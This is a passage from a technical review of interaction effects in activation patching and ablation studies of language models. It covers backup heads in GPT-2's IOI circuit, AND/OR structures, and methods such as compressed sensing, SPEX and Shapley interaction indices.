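| Greater-Than | The last two digits of a year become 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI | Unrelated names, none repeated | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI | Unrelated names, none repeated | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
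| Greater-Than | The last two digits of a year become 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

A formula explains why similar prompts give similar rankings. Let δ_M be the difference between the component's clean and corrupted outputs, and δ_R the corresponding difference in the rest of the residual stream. Then

I = δ_Mᵀ H δ_R

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the model's output with respect to the residual stream, averaged over the region between the four runs. The interaction is zero if either difference is zero, or if the later layers respond linearly.

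Suppose the residual stream is a single number z and the output is z². Starting from z = 0, the component adds m and the rest adds r. The interaction is (m + r)² − m² − r² = 2mr. Halving both differences, m and r, divides the interaction by four. When prompts are similar enough for the later layers to respond almost linearly, a component's effect shrinks in proportion to the difference in its output, so the interaction shrinks faster than the effect.

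Similar prompts therefore make the two rankings agree, but they can also hide part of the mechanism. When the corrupted prompt swaps the names, none of the four induction heads ranks in the top 26 under noising. One of them, L5H5, ranks second when the corrupted names are unrelated. The induction heads help detect that a name has occurred before, and a swapped sentence still contains a repeated name. Patching finds only the components that respond to the difference between the two prompts, so Heimersheim and Nanda recommend using several kinds of corrupted prompt.

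Whether components appear to interact also depends on the metric. If a component adds 2 to the logit difference in every context, it has no interaction on that scale. But with only two possible answers, moving the logit difference from 0 to 2 raises the right answer's probability by 38 percentage points, while moving it from 4 to 6 raises it by only 1.6. On the probability scale, the component would seem to interact with everything else that favours the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logit differences partly because most patching effects add up on that scale. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also used logit differences, so their interactions did not come from converting to probabilities.

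Some test models for interpretability methods have almost no interactions. Tracr compiles short programs into transformers, so researchers know the correct circuit in advance. In 99 of the 129 Tracr programs that Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested, every interaction was essentially zero. A method that ranks components correctly in these models may still fail in a trained model.

### AND and OR structures

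Heimersheim and Nanda had already used logic gates to explain why noising and denoising disagree. Suppose that a component C reads from A and B. In an AND structure, C works only if both inputs are clean. In an OR structure, either one is enough. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, add a third type, the ADDER, in which the inputs contribute separately. The four cells give each type its own pattern:

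| Structure | Both clean | One clean | Neither clean | Noising A | Denoising A | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| ADDER | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

When we patch one input at a time, noising misses both inputs of an OR structure because the other input is still clean, and denoising misses both inputs of an AND structure because the other input is still corrupted. L9H9 behaves much like an input to an OR structure, and L5H5 like an input to an AND structure.

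Chen and colleagues used this pattern to classify the connections between components. They searched GPT-2 small for important connections, once by noising and once by denoising. They labelled connections found only by noising as AND, those found only by denoising as OR, and those found by both as ADDER. To check the labels, they removed one or two connections leading into the same component. Removing two AND connections did about as much damage as removing one. Removing one OR connection did little damage. Removing two ADDER connections did much more damage than removing one.

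In the IOI circuit, OR structures almost always joined components with the same function, as expected of backups, while AND structures usually joined components with different functions. ADDER structures contributed the most to the output. But these labels depend on how many connections each search keeps. If noising keeps many more than denoising, some ADDER connections will look like AND connections, so Chen and colleagues made both searches keep the same number.

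Gates also describe only some interactions. The negative name mover L10H7 has a positive interaction, like an input to an AND structure, but it lowers the logit difference in both contexts. The positive interaction means that it lowers the logit difference less when the rest of the model is clean.

### Ranking errors without the interaction

Ranking heads by denoising alone would remove the interaction and put L9H9 back in first place, but it would hide other important heads. The IOI circuit has nine heads that detect the repeated name or pass on information about it: three duplicate token heads, four induction heads and two previous token heads. All nine rank in the top 26 under noising, but only L5H5 does under denoising, at rank 19.

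These heads act through other heads. In the corrupted run, no name is repeated, so the other heads that help detect repetition produce no repetition signal. Restoring one head's clean output therefore gives later heads only part of the signal they depend on. For a similar reason, L8H6 ranks first in importance by noising but 133rd by denoising.

Noising makes the opposite error. The four backup heads that resemble name movers rank between 4th and 12th by denoising but between 15th and 128th by noising.

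The main effect in the 2×2 table is the average of the two effects. Calculated from the published values, this average is 1.43 for L9H9 and about 0.6 for each of the next four heads. Three of those four are S-inhibition heads and one is a name mover, so both types rank near the top. But the average for L9H6, +0.31, does not show that the head helps in one context and hurts in the other. Reporting both effects would show this, and requires only one more patched run per component.

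### Knocking out the circuit and the whole set of heads

Researchers often test a circuit by ablating all its components at once. The joint effect equals the sum of the separate noising effects plus the interactions among the ablated components, so even exact single-component scores are not enough to predict it. These interactions seem to be concentrated among related heads. In the experiment by Gong and colleagues, the effects of ablating a random set of heads were roughly additive, unlike those of ablating the same number of name movers and backups.

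Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the 26 heads of the IOI circuit does more damage than ablating every head in the model. They replaced each head's output with its output on the corrupted prompt:

| Heads ablated | Drop in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 118 heads outside the circuit | 1.44 |
| The 26 heads in the circuit | 4.75 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

The same order held for 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so a few unusual sentences do not explain it. With the circuit intact, ablating the other heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44. With the circuit already ablated, doing so raises it by 4.75 − 3.68 = 1.07. The outside heads therefore help the model when the circuit works but favour the wrong name when it does not. The interaction between the two groups is 4.75 + 1.44 − 3.68 = 2.51, larger than the effect of the outside heads in either context. (The paper gives −2.52,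 because it defines interactions between components with the opposite sign and rounds later.)

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) had reported a similar result for connections between components. For both the IOI and Greater-Than circuits, knocking out the complete model did less damage than knocking out just the circuit when the replacement values came from altered prompts, but not when they were zeros. Knockout damage alone is therefore a poor measure of a circuit's quality, because it depends on the state of the other components and on the replacement values.

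### Two kinds of backup head

A head's interaction with the rest of the model does not show which components it interacts with. The four backups that resemble name movers all have negative interactions, which suggests that they are redundant with the name movers. If so, ablating the three name movers should increase their effects. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this for all eight backups, including these five:

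| Backup head | Interaction with the rest of the model | Noising effect, name movers intact | Noising effect, name movers ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| L10H10 | −0.37 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| L10H1 | −0.15 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| L10H6 | −0.13 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| L10H2 | −0.07 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| L11H2 | 0.00 | −0.36 | 0.24 |

L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0, three of the four, hardly respond to the loss of the name movers, so their negative interactions must come mostly from other parts of the model. L10H2 and L11H2 respond strongly to that loss, although they have little or no interaction with the rest of the model as a whole. L11H2 switches from harming performance to helping it.

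The results also bear on the disagreement about L10H6 in the previous section. Ablating all three name movers increases its effect by about half, which supports Gong and colleagues' view that it is a backup, though not a strong one. The two groups used different ablations, so the sizes of the effects are not comparable.

Tests of other pairs found AND-type dependence between the four S-inhibition heads and the nine heads that detect or pass on repetition. In all 36 pairs, ablating one head reduced the effect of ablating the other, by 0.004 to 0.503 logits. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) tested all 1,024 combinations of ten IOI heads and found the strongest synergy between the induction and S-inhibition heads, which independently supports this result.

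The negative name movers also depend on S-inhibition. Without L8H6, the harm done by L10H7 falls from 1.25 to 0.62 logits. The induction heads and the negative name movers therefore all have positive interactions with the rest of the model, even though the induction heads support the S-inhibition heads and the negative name movers counteract the benefit of those heads.

### Feed-forward blocks in the Greater-Than circuit

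Hidden overlap can occur among feed-forward blocks as well as attention heads. In the Greater-Than task, GPT-2 small completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next two digits should be greater than 32. Earlier research had described the first four feed-forward blocks, MLP0 to MLP3, mostly as a chain in which each block relies on those before it.

If two blocks form a chain, ablating the first already removes part of the second one's input, so ablating both should do less damage than the sum of their separate effects. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found this pattern for MLP0 with each of the others, and weakly for MLP1 with MLP3. They found the opposite for MLP1 with MLP2. Ablating MLP1 alone lowered the logit difference by 0.374 and ablating MLP2 alone lowered it by 0.517, but ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. This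 excess shows that their functions overlap. MLP2 also overlaps with MLP3, so it partly compensates for the loss of either neighbour.

There is less evidence from newer models. In *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, Khemais (2026) edited the weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct instead of patching its activations, and found a measurable interaction in three of five IOI examples.

### What patching one head at a time leaves undetermined

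Researchers often reuse a head's measured effect to predict what will happen after another head changes. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) asked in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* whether patching one head at a time can justify such predictions.

Suppose that head A feeds head B, and summarize their outputs by two numbers, a and b. When a researcher patches A, B recomputes its output, in the simplest case along a line b = ma + c. When the researcher patches B, A stays at its clean value a₀. Now consider the term

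g = (a − a₀)(b − ma − c)

The second factor is zero whenever only A is patched, and the first is zero whenever only B is patched. Two theories of how the heads combine can therefore differ by any multiple of g and still predict the same result for every single-head experiment. This is a form of the aliasing described for fractional designs.

Patching one head at a time leaves a larger share of a polynomial's degrees of freedom undetermined as the number of heads grows. With two heads, a cubic polynomial has 10 coefficients, and these experiments determine only 7 independent combinations of them, which leaves 30% undetermined. With five heads, a cubic has 56 coefficients and the experiments determine 16 combinations, which leaves 71.4%.

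These figures assume that each head responds exactly linearly to the others. Real heads do not, so patching a single head in a trained model gives some information about g, but usually not much. Kadu and colleagues examined 185 runs with pairs of attention layers in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. In 171 of them, the mean square of g was more than ten times larger when both layers were patched than when only one was. Single-site patching would therefore have trouble detecting this interaction.

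### A direct test on one connection

Kadu and colleagues then measured the interaction directly on the connection from S-inhibition heads to name movers in GPT-2 small. Let Y(u, v) be the logit difference when the S-inhibition head's output is set to u and the name mover's output to v. Their four-point contrast is

T = Y(u, v) − Y(u, clean) − Y(clean, v) + Y(clean, clean)

If T is zero, the name mover has the same effect whether or not the S-inhibition head is changed. Ordinary patching does not include the first two runs. When a researcher patches only the S-inhibition head, the name mover recomputes its output, so that output is neither v nor the clean value.

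The experiment covered 12 pairs of heads on three prompts and gave 31 usable runs, each with 256 combinations of u and v. The typical contrast in a run had a median of 0.007 logits across runs, or 2.62% of the name mover's typical effect. The contrast for a single combination could be much larger, and the largest in each run had a median of 17.4% of that effect.

A replication on 24 new prompts met both size limits the researchers had registered in advance. The stricter limit was 1% of the range of the name mover's effect, and the medians for the eight sentence templates were between 0.5% and 0.9%. In the first experiment this range was about 6.5 times the typical effect, so the limit allows a change of about 6.5% of that effect. A planned comparison with unrelated heads was inconclusive because most of their contrasts were too close to rounding error, so it is still unknown whether the connection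 has a larger interaction than an arbitrary pair of heads.

Kadu and colleagues also tried to predict the contrasts by fitting a cubic polynomial to the single-head data. The median error was 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for predicting no interaction. The contrasts were small for these heads, but single-head patching could not have established that.

### How both results can hold

S-inhibition heads influence a name mover mainly by changing which name it attends to, and therefore what it writes. Kadu and colleagues blocked this route by setting the name mover's output themselves, so their test measured only how the rest of the model combines the two heads' outputs. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated one head of a pair, they let the other head's output change in response.

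Consider a simple chain in which B copies A and the model's output equals B. Both start at 1 when clean and become 0 when corrupted:

| Run | Output if B responds to A | Output if B is held at its clean value |
|---|---|---|
| Both clean | 1 | 1 |
| Only A corrupted | 0 | 1 |
| Only B corrupted | 0 | 0 |
| Both corrupted | 0 | 0 |
| Interaction | 1 | 0 |

The first method finds a complete AND-type dependence between A and B, and the second finds no interaction. Both results are correct because A affects the output only through B, and nothing after B combines them nonlinearly.

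This does not explain L9H9's large interaction, because noising and denoising also fix that head's output. The difference comes from how much else changes. Kadu and colleagues changed one S-inhibition head and left the prompt and the other S-inhibition heads unchanged. Vaidyanathan and colleagues changed everything that reaches the later layers without passing through L9H9, including the names in the text. L9H9's effect fell by 89% between the corrupted and the clean context, whereas a name mover's effect typically changes by only a few percent when a single S-inhibition head changes. A researcher could therefore reuse a name mover's score after a small upstream change if the name mover's output is held fixed, but not after a change of prompt.

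## Measuring interactions among many components

In interpretability, testing a configuration takes only forward passes through a trained model, so researchers can test thousands. In *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), it took 1.7 seconds on one GPU to ablate a chosen set of heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and grade its answers to 120 questions. The network stays the same, so there is no seed noise, and the main uncertainty comes from the choice of prompts.

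However, a language model has far more components to ablate than a training recipe has. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 2^144 (about 2 × 10^43) subsets. The Llama model has 1,024 heads, which form 523,776 pairs. Testing every pair would take ten days at 1.7 seconds each. Researchers who already know one important group of heads can use conditional co-ablation to look for its backups. Otherwise, they need an efficient way to choose which subsets to test.

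### Three components in four runs

One approach is to ablate many subsets of several components each and treat every result as a linear equation. Let a_i be 1 if component i is ablated and 0 if it is not. The drop in the score is then

drop = Σ x_i a_i + Σ x_ij a_i a_j + error

where x_i is the effect of ablating i alone. A positive x_ij means that ablating both i and j does more damage than the sum of their separate effects. The products a_i a_j are simply extra columns in the table of equations, so the model remains linear in the unknown effects.

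Take three components, A, B and C, and four runs:

| Ablated | Columns equal to 1 | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A, B, AB | 3 |
| A and C | A, C, AC | 2 |
| B and C | B, C, BC | 2 |
| A, B and C | All six | 5 |

Without the pair columns, the first three equations give x_A = 1.5, x_B = 1.5 and x_C = 0.5. These values predict a drop of 3.5 in the fourth run, but the actual drop is 5, so the effects are not additive.

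Adding the pair columns gives six unknowns but only four equations, so infinitely many solutions fit. Only one, x_C = 2 and x_AB = 3, has fewer than three nonzero terms. If few effects are large, this is the most plausible solution. It implies that A and B can each compensate for the other's ablation, so ablating A alone would have no effect. A fifth run could check this.

When results are noisy, researchers often use the Lasso, a regression that penalizes the total size of the coefficients and so sets many of them to zero. According to the theory of compressed sensing, finding k nonzero effects among N candidates takes a number of well-chosen runs roughly proportional to k log(N/k). For 20 effects among GPT-2 small's 144 heads, k log(N/k) is about 40. Adding every pair of heads as a candidate raises N to 10,440 but raises k log(N/k) only to about 125.

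### How many heads to ablate at once

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, left out the pair columns and treated interactions as noise. They looked for the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that matter most for a task, then set those heads to zero. The table compares the resulting drops in accuracy, in percentage points, on school mathematics and on prompts that elicit swearing:

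| Search method | Runs | Mathematics | Swearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One head at a time, repeated after each removal | 5,120 | 55.4 | 87.5 |
| One head at a time, single round | 1,024 | 47.9 | 59.9 |
| Balanced random subsets and Lasso | 100 or 200 | 48.4 | 85.4 |

On the swearing task, ablating random subsets of heads found a set whose removal did much more damage than the set found by a single round of one-at-a-time ablations, and it took a fifth as many runs. Interactions could explain this. A one-at-a-time ablation tests each head while all its possible backups are on, but a random subset often removes some of those backups too. Repeating the one-at-a-time round after each removal has a similar advantage.

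The share of heads ablated in each run affects what the coefficients of an additive model mean. If each head is off in half of the runs, independently of the others, its coefficient estimates the factorial main effect. If only a few heads are off at a time, the coefficient is closer to the leave-one-out effect. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that ablating single heads had little effect on most examples, and that ablating 75% of the heads in each run and fitting a regression gave better results.

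### Deciding whether to add pairs

In *Mechanistic Tomography*, Erramilli (2026) proposes a procedure for choosing how complex the model of effects should be:

1. Start with the cheapest option, which is gradients if they are available and otherwise an additive model fitted to subset ablations.
2. Test its predictions on interventions that were not used to fit it.
3. If the predictions are wrong by a common factor, correct them with a few extra runs.
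4. If the error still exceeds the noise, add pair terms, and keep them only if they reliably reduce the error on new interventions.
5. If a pattern remains in the errors, try different units, such as neurons instead of heads.

Erramilli first tried pair terms on a simulated system with 64 components, where only four of the 2,080 possible single and pair terms were nonzero. Additive models explained less than half of the variation in new results, even with 256 runs. A sparse model with pair terms identified the right pairs and predicted new results accurately after 64 to 72 runs. Testing each pair separately would take 2,016 runs. With more noise, the search could still find the right pairs even when it estimated their effects too poorly to predict new results. A researcher can remeasure a suspected pair with the four-point test.

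The procedure led to different decisions on two real models. In GPT-2 small, Erramilli ablated 240 subsets of 13 heads from the IOI circuit: three name movers, eight backups and two negative name movers. The additive model used the number of heads ablated in each group, and each pair term multiplied two of these numbers. The table gives the average error on held-out subsets, in logits, and R², the share of the variation that the model explains:

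| Model | Error | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.386 | 0.752 |
| With name movers × backups | 0.377 | 0.774 |
| With backups × negative name movers | 0.386 | 0.754 |
| With name movers × negative name movers | 0.259 | 0.887 |
| With all three | 0.236 | 0.907 |

The most useful interaction term is the one between the name movers and the negative name movers, rather than the better-known one between the name movers and their backups. In a separate test of whole groups, ablating the negative name movers raised the logit difference by 2.27 when the name movers were on, but by only 0.44 when the name movers were off and there was less to suppress. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that one negative name mover, L10H7, becomes helpful once the name movers are ablated, so that ablating it as well lowers the logit difference by 0.27.

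Erramilli took the three groups of heads from earlier research, so there were three pairs of groups to measure instead of 78 pairs of heads. The experiment therefore shows which known groups interact but does not search for unknown groups. The prediction test also used only one sentence template.

In Qwen-2.5-7B, the interventions shifted the residual stream along eight directions that separate harmful from harmless prompts, one in each of eight layers. The outcome was how strongly Qwen favoured refusing over complying. An additive model predicted this outcome with an R² of 0.983 on new interventions and prompts, and adding interaction terms for all 28 pairs of directions made no detectable difference. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction in error ran from −3.6% to 5.7%, so a small benefit is possible.

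The Qwen result does not show that larger models have weaker interactions. The published errors imply that the outcome had a standard deviation of only about 0.036 in log probability, whereas the IOI ablations could shift the logit difference by more than 2. An additive model fits better when interventions are mild, just as it does in activation patching when the prompts are similar.

### SPEX and ProxySPEX

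Pair columns cannot represent interactions among three or more components. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, search for higher-order terms as well. The user supplies a system with up to about 1,000 on/off parts and measures its score for each subset that the algorithm requests. SPEX returns a short list of large terms F(T) in the expansion

y(S) = Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| F(T)

where S is the set of ablated parts and the sum covers all sets T. Each F(T) is half the factorial contrast for T. SPEX uses this expansion because it handles noise better than the Möbius expansion. A Möbius term for k parts adds and subtracts 2^k single results, so the variance of its noise is 2^k times that of one result. F(T) is an average over all subsets.

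SPEX deliberately makes use of aliasing:

1. It requests a fraction of the subsets, so that many terms share each contrast. If large terms are rare, many contrasts contain only one.
2. It requests the same fraction again several times, with the settings of selected parts reversed. As in a fold-over, each reversal flips the signs of some terms, and the pattern of flips identifies the large term in a contrast. An error-correcting code determines which parts to reverse, so the search can tolerate some noise.
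3. It subtracts each term it has identified from the other contrasts, which may reveal more terms.

SPEX takes about 20,000 runs for 100 parts, but the number of runs grows only logarithmically with the number of parts. It can fail if there are too many large terms, because they overlap in the same contrasts. Kang and colleagues tested it on the words, sentences and image patches in a model's input, not on the model's internal components.

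ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many runs because it relies on a form of hierarchy, in which large interactions usually have large lower-order terms. When Butler and colleagues removed one member at a time from the largest terms on two tasks, on average more than 80% of the resulting smaller sets were also among the largest terms. ProxySPEX measures random subsets and fits boosted decision trees, which add up the predictions of many small trees. A tree that splits on head A and then on head B can represent their interaction, and an exact calculation converts the trees into F(T) terms. The method works less well when a large interaction has no large lower-order terms, as Butler and colleagues confirmed with simulated five-way interactions.

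They also applied ProxySPEX to the Llama model, analyzing 96 attention heads from three layers at a time. Measuring 5,000 random subsets took about two and a half hours. They used the fitted terms to decide which heads to remove, and the pruned models did better on new history questions than models pruned with an additive Lasso. The test had only 111 questions, so each accuracy has a standard error of up to 4.7 percentage points.

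Interactions, particularly those within a layer, accounted for more of the variation in later layers. But the researchers scaled up the remaining heads' output to make up for the missing ones, by a factor that depended on how many heads were left in the layer. This scaling can itself create interactions within a layer, so the comparison with interactions across layers is uncertain.

Bair and colleagues compared their additive method with ProxySPEX on school mathematics. Ablating the five heads their method ranked highest lowered accuracy by 41.1 points, compared with 41.9 points for the top five from ProxySPEX. Their method used 300 runs to cover all 1,024 heads, while ProxySPEX used 500 runs to cover 96. Although ProxySPEX had only a tenth of its usual budget, the result suggests that researchers can often find the most important heads without estimating interactions. Interactions may matter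 more when researchers remove many heads at once.

### Shapley interaction indices

Shapley interaction indices extend the Shapley value from single components to groups. The input is a score for each subset of components, and the output is one number per group. For components i and j, the standard index averages

y(C ∪ {i, j}) − y(C ∪ {i}) − y(C ∪ {j}) + y(C)

over all sets C of other components, giving equal total weight to each size of C. *KernelSHAP-IQ* (2024) notes that an exact calculation takes 2^n runs, or about a million for twenty components.

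*SHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and Muschalik, 2023) estimates the indices from a random sample of subsets and uses every run to update all the estimates. However, the number of groups grows quickly with the number of components, and Butler and colleagues report that this approach does not scale beyond about 20 components.

The indices can also be hard to interpret. Fumagalli and colleagues list three definitions, which divide higher-order interactions differently. In the earlier example, three parts raise the score by 8 points, but only when all three are on. The standard index gives each pair a value of 4. Another, the Shapley–Taylor index, gives each pair 8/3 when computed only up to pairs, but zero when it also includes the group of three, which then receives all 8 points. A positive value for a pair therefore doesn't prove that the two components interact without a third.

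*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* proposes reporting, for each pair of components, the largest positive and largest negative interaction found in any context. This makes it possible to see when a pair is redundant in some contexts and synergistic in others. Noise tends to inflate both numbers, because each is the most extreme of many estimates.

### Hessian-vector products

Researchers with access to a model's gradients can estimate effects without running each ablation. Attribution patching multiplies the change δ in a component's output by the gradient of the score, and one backward pass gives the gradients for all components. The estimate assumes that the score is linear in δ. The largest term it omits is usually ½δᵀHδ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. A Hessian-vector product computes Hδ by differentiating the gradient again, without constructing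 H.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, use this term to correct the estimated effect of each component, at about three times the cost of a backward pass. They also tested dividing the change into five steps and correcting each one. The table shows the average error for the five most important components on the IOI task, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
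|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |

In Pythia, the change was too large for the local curvature to predict its effect well, so a single correction more than doubled the error.

These corrections cover only each component's own curvature. The interaction between two components comes from the cross term δ_iᵀH_ijδ_j. Zhang and Wang estimate that measuring all the cross terms among n components would take a number of Hessian-vector products proportional to n². In principle n products are enough, because one product along component i's change gives its cross terms with every other component. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so measuring all their cross terms would take 144 products per pair of prompts.

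Erramilli reduced the number of products further by assuming sparsity, and recovered the interactions in the 64-component simulation with 12 to 24 products. That system was exactly quadratic, so its local curvature predicted large changes as well as small ones. In a real model, the cross terms may be wrong for a full ablation. The method requires a differentiable score, such as a logit difference, so it cannot use accuracy on sampled answers.

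### Ablation method and choice of units

All these methods measure interactions for a particular kind of ablation. Erramilli repeated the IOI group test with mean ablation and zero ablation:

| Interaction | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers × negative name movers | 1.83 | 1.68 |
| Name movers × backups | 1.08 | 1.27 |
| All three groups | 0.32 | 0.60 |

With zero ablation, the order of the two pairs stays the same, but the three-way term almost doubles. The separate effect of the name movers also appears to change sign. Mean ablating them lowers the logit difference by 0.30, while the published results for zero ablation imply a rise of about 0.12.

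Khemais explains that activation patching, which resamples activations from another prompt, measures how much a component's contribution differs between the two prompts, while ablation measures its whole contribution on one prompt. A head that contributes equally to both prompts has no patching effect, but removing it may do considerable damage. Researchers should therefore not combine results from different ablation methods in one set of equations.

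The same computation may or may not involve an interaction, depending on the choice of units. Erramilli used Tracr to compile a program that detects the letter A followed by B. If one unit is the finished detector, an additive model predicts the result perfectly. If the units only record the previous letter and the current one, the additive model explains about half of the variation, and adding the product of those two units restores a perfect fit.
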